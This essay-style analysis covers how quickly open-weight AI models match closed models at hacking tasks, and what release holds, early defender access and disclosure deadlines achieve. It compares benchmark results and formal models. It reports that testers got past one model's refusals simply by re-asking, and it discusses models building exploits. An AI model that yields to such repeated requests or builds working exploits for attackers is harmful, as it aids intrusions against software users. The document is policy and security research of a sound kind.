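AISI concluded that open models trailed frontier closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. An attacker could also buy about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, although each DeepSeek run would make less progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals simply by asking again.

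The lag was longer on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the reading is plausible. AISI is more cautious, since it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

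AISI's most important warning is that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI measured the lag by taking today's best open model and finding the age of the closed model it matches, so this backward-looking measure covers only capabilities that open models have already reached. A developer deciding whether to hold back a new model needs a forward-looking estimate of how long open models will take to match it.

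The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, which passed the same threshold 4.3 months later. Nobody could have measured that gap until R1 passed the threshold. The same analysis mentions that closed models could look further ahead than they are, because the first model past a threshold has often had a lucky result and benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones.

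### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the latest estimates

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in hosted form on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together between those dates. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best US models but ahead of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, and The Decoder gives the leading US models' average as 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

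On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models finished in six and seven. An attacker may care more about that one success than about the average, because at a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of working at least once. However, the range has no defenders, and those at a real company may notice the failed attempts.

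Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in hosted form on 14 August and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic then ran the open model on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, an open-weight model had nearly matched it on this test. Anthropic has some interest in the result, because it competes with Z.ai and has reportedly asked the US government to consider limits on open models built through unauthorised distillation. However, a company rarely gains by reporting that a rival's free model is almost as good as its own.

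Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the closed frontier. In October, Epoch AI's index of several hacking benchmarks placed the model where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI regards as a big jump in exploit development. GLM-5.3 also completed, at least once, three of thirteen multistage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that closed models had begun a similar progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

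Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so some tests of flaw-finding partly measure memory. Closed models also use remembered code, so this may not change the lag much.

Estimates of the lag in general AI ability also vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up slightly from about three in October 2025, whereas AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using benchmarks that were less public. Lags seem to be shortest on well-known tests of single skills and longest on private tests or long tasks. A developer estimating when criminals could run a complete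 attack should probably plan around the longer figures, and one worried about a single skill, such as writing exploits, around the shorter ones.

The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money and that closed developers will pull ahead by training on feedback from users of their agents. A leading developer that withholds a model from the public collects less of that feedback, so it may lose some of this advantage.

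### A four-month hold that buys two months

Suppose a rival intends to publish open weights. It needs 7 months to reach a capability on its own, or 5 months once it can distil a public model. These numbers are invented but close to the measured lags. If the first developer releases its model immediately, the rival's substitute appears at month 5. If the developer holds the model for 4 months, distillation would take the rival until month 9. The rival finishes on its own at month 7, so the 4-month hold delays the substitute by only 2 months.

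More generally, if T is the time the rival needs alone, D the time it needs with a public model to distil, and H the length of the hold:

arrival of the substitute = the smaller of T and H + D

When distillation is the faster method, the time gained is the smaller of H and T − D. In the example, a two-month hold would have gained as much time as a four-month one.

Even two months may overstate the delay, because the calculation treats the rival's own work and distillation as separate projects. Suppose instead that the rival works alone for 4 months, then uses the newly public model to shorten the remaining 3 months of work by the same 5-to-7 ratio. It finishes at about month 6.1, so the hold delays it by little more than one month. An announcement can also shorten the delay. If the news that the capability exists leads the rival to spend more and finish alone in 6 months, the hold delays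 it by only one month, even if it cannot distil anything until the hold ends.

This calculation assumes that the first developer hosts its model with safeguards good enough to keep attackers from misusing it. If the developer instead plans to publish the weights, or hosts a model whose safeguards are easy to get around, a four-month hold keeps the capability from attackers for four months longer. The calculation also treats attackers as a single group, although some will take up a substitute sooner than others.

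### Restricting the capability or preparing for it

In the example, defenders with early access have seven months to prepare instead of five. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". The buffer lasts from a capability's first demonstration until it is widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

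Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that the danger is real but thinks such controls cannot work indefinitely. Governments can find the developers of frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, because those models need huge computing clusters. But a terrorist who wants help making smallpox needs only a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

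She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner still favours limited delays, because they lengthen the buffer. Forecasting a capability earlier also lengthens it, because preparation can start sooner. Announcing a capability may bring the rival's model forward by a month, but most hospitals and power companies can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. Toner's suggestions for using the time include training infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Few of these require access to the withheld model, so a public warning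 could help many defenders who would never be on a list of partners.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, are more sceptical of restriction in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think it can gain a few months at most, which is about what the measured lags suggest, and that governments should urgently invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet, society responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and installing patches faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Later, anyone could download automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

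Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a society that had not prepared. GLM-5.3's jump from post-training alone was a small event of this kind. Their other objection is that keeping a capability scarce for years would require governments to license models and control what researchers publish, and that governments would probably demand more power with each new technology.

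They accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience so far, which weakens their case somewhat. Resilience requires thousands of organisations to act, whereas a company can withhold a model on its own.

Bernardi and colleagues see the two approaches as complements. They take as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and look for ways to make misuse harder, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. A company worried about AI-written phishing emails could hide its staff's contact details, restrict sensitive files to a few people and plant false documents among the real ones, and none of these measures depends on which developer's model the attacker uses.

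Critics reply that people cannot adapt to some harms in time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Biology is probably the harder case. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to build defences against weaker ones, but warn that this may fail in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten control over these now. Tighter control would help, but might not stop a capable group that already has a laboratory. Toner admits that very fast progress could leave a buffer too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

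The critics' point is a good reason to want more time, but one developer's hold may not provide enough. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to prepare. If the hold delays the substitute from month 5 to month 7, the hospitals are exposed for 17 months instead of 19. A software maintainer who needs 6 months to repair a set of flaws would be exposed for one month without the hold and not at all with it.

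## Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

Delaying a release keeps the capability from both attackers and defenders, so the value of the delay depends on which group would have gained more from access. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide this for published research. The paper covers only the effect on deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. A finding that publication would help attackers more is therefore a reason for caution, but not a full case against publishing.

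### What decides who gains more

Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". They might work it out themselves or get it from other attackers. Another research group might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that possibility out of the decision. They want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the next one. This conflicts with assessments of marginal risk, which include what others will do. Marginal risk seems right for a developer estimating what its own delay will achieve, since that depends on its rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach seems right for a field choosing a norm, because the field can't take its own members' behaviour as given.

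Attackers must also notice and understand what is disclosed, and they may need money, equipment and further knowledge before they can use it to do harm. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer releases. A new scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training. Ready-made exploit code extends the zone to people with almost no expertise, and a model that writes exploits on request probably does the same.

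Defenders also gain little from a warning about an obvious misuse they already know about, but a warning about one hidden flaw among thousands can be very useful. The benefit then depends on how many people work on a solution and whether a good one exists. Some weaknesses are superficial, but others are part of how a system works, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

The solution then has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change the code on a server and protect every visitor at once. Door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely publish such findings.

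### Why software norms may not suit AI research

Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

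They object to AI researchers borrowing the conclusion without checking the facts behind it. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics used arguments from the same field to call for immediate publication. One of two students who rebuilt the model pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosure, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

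Much AI misuse exploits people's habits instead of flaws in code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. A telephone company could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to monitor calls, pay for a great deal of computing and flag innocent conversations. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. When the team that built Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them.

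Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They were writing in 2020 about outputs such as fake voices and text. Their argument applies less directly to a model that finds software flaws, because vendors can patch those flaws.

A researcher who publishes a flaw reveals one weakness in one product, usually after warning the vendor, but releasing a flaw-finding model in effect reveals every weakness the model can find in any program, including programs that nobody has examined yet. The usual case for disclosure therefore applies to the model's release only if maintainers can keep up with the volume of flaws.

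### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. Each side finds its flaws at random, and defenders immediately deal with every flaw they find. As long as A and D are no larger than N, attackers can expect to hold this many zero-days:

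expected zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the chance that defenders have missed any given flaw. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that defenders missed a given flaw | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

If attackers and defenders each go from finding one flaw to finding five, attackers benefit because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but going from five to ten helps defenders because they then miss few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one covers the whole front. They call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

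They thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. Better tools might only move both sides up the first half of the curve. But attackers and defenders with similar tools may find the same flaws, which favours defenders. In the long run, defenders should win if they can find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only half of it before attackers strike, the number of flaws attackers can use is 0.95 when each side finds one flaw, 3.75 when each finds five, and 5 when each finds ten, so extra effort by both sides always helps attackers. In this version of the model, extra effort can start to help defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find. A powerful flaw-finding model could therefore leave an organisation worse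 off if the organisation receives a long list of flaws and has nobody to fix them.

### How long should a vendor have?

Software is the best place to test these ideas because people have argued about disclosure there for decades and kept records. Typically, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, waits a fixed period for a patch, and then publishes the flaw whether or not the patch is ready.

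Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a vendor should have to patch a vulnerability before it is published. A planner who cares about everyone's losses sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor bears the full cost of hurrying but only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to be slower than the planner would like. The threat of publication encourages it to speed up. The best deadline lies somewhere between publishing at once, which would leave users defenceless while the vendor works, and never publishing, which would remove the pressure on the vendor.

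A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a secret flaw causes 1 unit of harm a day, because few attackers know about it, and a published flaw without a patch causes 10. The vendor needs at least 40 days to write a patch, and takes 200 days if nobody presses it to move faster.

| Policy | Day the patch arrives | Harm before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 40 | 400 |
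| 40-day deadline | 40 | 40 |
| 90-day deadline | 90 | 90 |
| Never publish | 200 | 200 |

Researchers rarely know how long a vendor needs to write a patch, so they can't assume the 40-day deadline is best. If half of all vendors need 90 days, a 40-day deadline causes 290 units of harm on average, because the slower vendors' customers spend 50 days with a published flaw and no patch. A 90-day deadline still causes 90 units. A deadline meant for all vendors therefore has to be longer than the fastest vendor needs. The best-known norm is 90 days, which Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, made popular in the 2010s.

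Some evidence suggests that disclosure pushes vendors to release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure makes a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The Shape of Code (2016) replotted the same researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and questioned whether publicity speeds up patches, because the raw curves do not show it. However, raw curves can make private reporting look faster than it is if people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

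### What attackers do after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to recognise. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. During that time, some of the flaws went from secret to published, or from published to patched.

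In a simple comparison, published flaws drew 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than flaws that were still secret. The increase was only 0.11 in a regression that controlled for lasting differences between flaws, and for time and location. The estimated effect of patching a published flaw even changed direction, from a reduction of 0.48 attacks a day in the simple comparison to an increase of 0.17 in the regression.

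A further analysis that accounted for the time since each flaw was published and patched helps explain the conflict. Attacks fell sharply when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public. When the patch itself revealed an unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days after for flaws with one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches how to build exploits. The numbers are rough because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and honeypots cannot record attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

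Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, summarise their 2012 study of 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. They took files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched old download records for any that had circulated before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for as long as 30 months, but for 15 of the 18 flaws they had hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

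Attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times after a software flaw was disclosed. Among flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. A few attackers seem to use a flaw quietly against chosen targets while it is secret, and after disclosure many attackers use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

The study by Bilge and Dumitras does not show that disclosure made things 100,000 times worse. They counted malicious files, some of which were probably repackaged copies, and the number of files doesn't measure the number of victims. Without disclosure, the quiet attacks could also have gone on for years. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, where defenders have the most to gain from disclosure.

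How the researcher discloses a flaw also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more targets under full disclosure than under more limited disclosure. Temple University course notes on this research add that the total volume of attacks stayed the same, because they came earlier in the flaw's life and ended sooner. Earlier attacks are worse for the many organisations that are slow to patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a 15-month study in which attackers were ahead for about nine months, exploiting flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead for six.

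### Do attackers find the same flaws?

Disclosure is easiest to defend if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, fixing one hardly affects attackers' chance of finding another, while publishing it gives them one they might never have found.

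In a 2004 exchange about the paper, Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins. A critic replied that, in his experience, researchers often find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. His position matches the first part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where each side finds only a small share of the flaws.

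Some evidence suggests that flaws do run out. Ozment found signs of this in the operating system OpenBSD (*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*), but his later work with more data showed that the decline started later and was slower than he had first thought.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, measured rediscovery directly, using data on more than 200 real zero-day flaws and their exploits. Almost 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before anyone disclosed them, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a given year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day deadline is about 1.4%.

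This supports Rescorla less strongly than it seems to, because Ablon counts a flaw as rediscovered only if someone else finds and discloses it. A flaw that two attackers find and both keep secret does not count, so the true rate must be at least somewhat higher. The rate also varies between products and over time. Naked Security reports that the rediscovery rate for flaws in the Chrome browser rose from 2% in 2009 to 19.1% in 2016, possibly because more people were looking or because they had become better at it. *Taking Stock* (2017), another study of rediscovery, urges policymakers to examine more rigorously the downsides of keeping flaws secret.

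AI will probably raise rediscovery rates, since many people can now use similar models to search the same code for flaws. If outsiders found half of all secret flaws within a year, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day deadline would be about 16%. That would considerably weaken Rescorla's case for silence.

### What AI does to the 90-day deadline

In the RAND study, the median time to build a working exploit for a known flaw was 22 days. By 2026, AI models could do much of this work. In the ExploitBench tests described earlier, even GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built complete exploits in about one attempt in eight. These tests show that a job that used to take a specialist weeks is now open to people who can pay for computing time, though they don't measure how many days criminals need in practice. A public patch helps these people by showing them where to look.

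Shortening the 90-day deadline is the right response only under some conditions. In the earlier example with fast and slow vendors, a 40-day deadline is better than a 90-day one if a secret flaw causes more than half as much daily harm as a published one. If AI made rediscovery so common that a secret flaw caused 8 units of harm a day, while a published one still caused 10, the average harm would be 570 units with the 40-day deadline and 720 with the 90-day one. If AI instead makes secret and published flaws more dangerous in the same proportion, the total harm rises but the best deadline does not change. AI can also help vendors write and test patches faster, which would make a shorter deadline less risky.

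A shorter deadline does not shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation. Project Zero tries to protect users in this period by waiting up to 30 days after a prompt patch before publishing technical details. That helps less if an attacker can use a model to compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the vendor fixed. A hospital that takes 30 days to install patches is at risk for 14 days if attackers need 16 days to start, as they did on average in the honeypot study, but for 29 days if they need only one. To reduce that risk, the hospital needs faster installation or some other protection while it waits.

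### Why biology is different

In biology, there may be no equivalent of a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, decades after scientists identified the virus. Even the first covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Publishing may still favour defence when scientists can develop a treatment in a reasonable time, but an attacker can choose a pathogen for which they can't.

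Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions for a shift towards defence look hard to meet for such attacks. Defenders would need to cover nearly every pathogen an attacker might use, and knowing about a pathogen would have to be enough to stop it. General protections such as clean indoor air, protective equipment and checks on synthetic DNA orders come closest to meeting these conditions, because they work against many pathogens.

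| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a fix | Often weeks | Usually months or years, and sometimes there is no fix |
| How the fix spreads | Automatic updates on many devices, slow manual work on others | Manufacture, transport and treatment of each person |
| What attackers still need | Sometimes only a computer and a target | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| What defenders lose if a model refuses | A lot, because proving a flaw is real can require an exploit | Less, because most protective work does not need the most dangerous details |

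The last row matters for release decisions. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, and much dangerous biological knowledge is similar. An engineer improving hospital ventilation does not need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, but a software maintainer may need the same help that an intruder wants. So a developer can refuse the most dangerous biology requests for years while doing fairly little harm to defenders, but each month it refuses to find software flaws, maintainers go without a tool they could use.

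Refusals in biology still hinder legitimate research. Some researchers need dangerous details, for example to judge which animal viruses might start to spread among people. Filters also block harmless work that resembles dangerous work, and Anthropic's block on most biology questions in its public model probably affected some people designing gene therapies. A developer can reduce this problem by giving vetted laboratories separate access, or by blocking only the few tasks that would help an attacker most.

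## When does giving defenders access first reduce harm?

Even if request filters cannot easily tell maintainers from intruders, a developer can still give maintainers access first. This early-access window is most useful if defenders install their fixes before attackers get an equivalent AI model elsewhere, and if the chosen defenders maintain enough of the software that attackers would target. Three formal models from 2026 make these conditions more precise, and they differ mainly in what attackers can do during the window.

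### A race between pipelines of unequal length

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and announces how many weeks the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. Zero weeks means a public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, in which neither side gets the model. The attacker and defender then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

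The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can work backwards from it to an exploit without having found the flaw. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on which generation of model that side has, except for shipping, which always succeeds.

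A shipped patch protects users gradually, as they install it. One week's attack on one flaw causes this much damage:

damage = d × (1 − a × w)

Here d is the damage when nobody has the patch, a is the share of users who install it each week, and w is the number of weeks since it shipped. The damage stops falling at zero, when everyone has installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues set d at 1 and a at 0.11, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw, so full protection takes about nine weeks.

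To find out how a given window would turn out, they solve the game backwards from the last week, assuming that both sides play as well as possible. The developer then picks the window that gives the highest pay-off:

developer's pay-off = U − k × W

U is the defender's welfare, a negative number that adds up the damage and a small penalty for each defensive action. W is the number of weeks the attacker has to wait, and k is the developer's loss from each week of delay.

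Nobody can observe the success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five members, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to estimate them. The panel used benchmark results and developers' own safety documents. It put the chance of building an exploit in a given week at 4% with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. Its estimate for successfully testing a patch rose from 12% to 37%.

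A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. The panel's estimates therefore imply the following times for a single flaw, leaving aside exploits built from patches.

| Who has which model | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
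| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22, on a scale where 1 equals a week's damage from a flaw that nobody has patched. Both sides got faster, but users still took nine weeks to install a patch. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the *Through the Looking-Glass* character who has to run to stay in the same place.

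The defender's longer pipeline, which they blame, can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-4o the defender's four steps take less time on average than the attacker's two. The panel also thought that AI had improved exploit-building more than any other skill, and this part of the result is only as reliable as the panel's judgement.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives some support to the general finding with a different kind of model, in which exploits multiply while defenders discover and patch them. At first the attackers' net growth rate is 0.15, below the defenders' discovery rate of 0.25 and patching rate of 0.20, and the expected total is 34 exploits. Doubling the underlying capability of both sides raises the attackers' net rate to 0.55 and the patching rate to 1.20, but the discovery rate only to 0.50. Attackers now outpace discovery, and the expected total grows without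 limit. Equal improvements on both sides can therefore leave defenders worse off, though the two models differ in which step holds defenders back.

### The 24-week window

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best early-access window for defenders is 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days. Compared with a public release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and brings attack frequency back down from 0.34 to 0.27. An embargo does worse than the window because it withholds the new model from the defender as well as the attacker.

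The 24-week figure should not be taken very seriously. It assumes that each week of delay costs the developer k = 0.05, or a twentieth of the damage one unpatched flaw does in a week. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost, so they tried a range of values, and the best window shrank as the cost rose. The figure also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. A real flaw-finding model may find thousands, and the game becomes too large to solve long before that. Because k covers only the developer's own cost, even a correct answer could be shorter or longer than society would want.

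The finding that some window of early access is better than none is more robust. When Landolt and colleagues drew the success rates at random from the range of the panel's estimates, a window was best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. However, the panel was one language model playing five characters, and its estimates probably vary less than those of five human experts would.

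A more serious problem is the assumption that the attacker cannot get a substitute and must use the previous generation of model until the window closes, whatever other developers do. The measured lag for open-weight models is four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks. If a substitute arrived after 17 weeks, the last seven weeks of a 24-week window would still cost the developer money but would no longer keep the attacker behind.

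### Whom does withholding delay?

Daniel Commey builds his model around substitutes. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, he points out that restriction delays only those who have no other route to the capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. A volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software usually can't. Commey compares four policies:

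- controlled access, in which approved users work with a hosted or otherwise restricted model;
- a defender-first window, followed by publication of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication with few restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. A group with substitution rate s waits 1/s years on average, and its chance of finding a substitute in any given week stays the same until it finds one. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 13 months on average, while ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for substitutes and mostly misuse whatever is easy to get.

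He then measures how much time each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight:

discounted years of access = s / (ρ × (s + ρ))

The discount rate ρ controls how quickly that weight falls. At his value of 0.35, a year from now counts about 30% less than today. Attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 each under immediate release. The number of discounted years always rises with s, so restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders exactly when the attackers substitute faster.

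This is not enough to justify release. At the baseline rates, after a year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still having no substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Release would therefore add somewhat more to defenders' access than to these attackers'. But it would add most to the access of opportunistic attackers, nearly all of whom would still lack the capability. If attackers instead had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to attackers' access as to defenders', because most defenders would already have found a substitute.

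Commey derives a threshold above which publishing the weights is better than controlled access, using a simplified version of the model in which harm grows in proportion to capability. Suppose that H is all the harm sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Let G be the net value of everything else that changes with release, which includes better defence and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. His condition can then be rearranged so that release is better if

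G > H × ρ/(s + ρ)

where s is now the sophisticated attackers' rate. The fraction is the share of their harm that controlled access prevents. At the baseline values it is 27%, because for the other 73% of the discounted future these attackers have a substitute anyway. With invented values of 100 for H and 40 for G, release wins if s is above 0.525, which means that attackers find a substitute in less than 23 months on average. If G is negative, because opportunistic misuse outweighs the benefits, controlled access wins however fast sophisticated attackers are. If G is greater than H, release always wins.

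In the extreme case, the attacker is a state that already has an equivalent model, and restricting access prevents none of the harm it does. The argument for restriction then has to rest on opportunistic attackers and irreversible losses.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.35, controlled access would prevent only 5% of the sophisticated attackers' harm. With a rate that low, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present, so a delay of about a year matters little compared with the permanent gains and losses from release. Commey kept this rate fixed when he varied his other assumptions.

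His substitution rates also stay the same however strictly the developer restricts access, though in practice tighter restrictions might give people more reason to look elsewhere. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models this response formally, with users choosing between monitored and unmonitored channels according to their relative costs. In the model, a policy that changes those costs can steer users as intended, have little effect, or push them towards unmonitored channels.

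### The chance that defenders finish first

For a window to give selected defenders a head start, they have to get their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × t))

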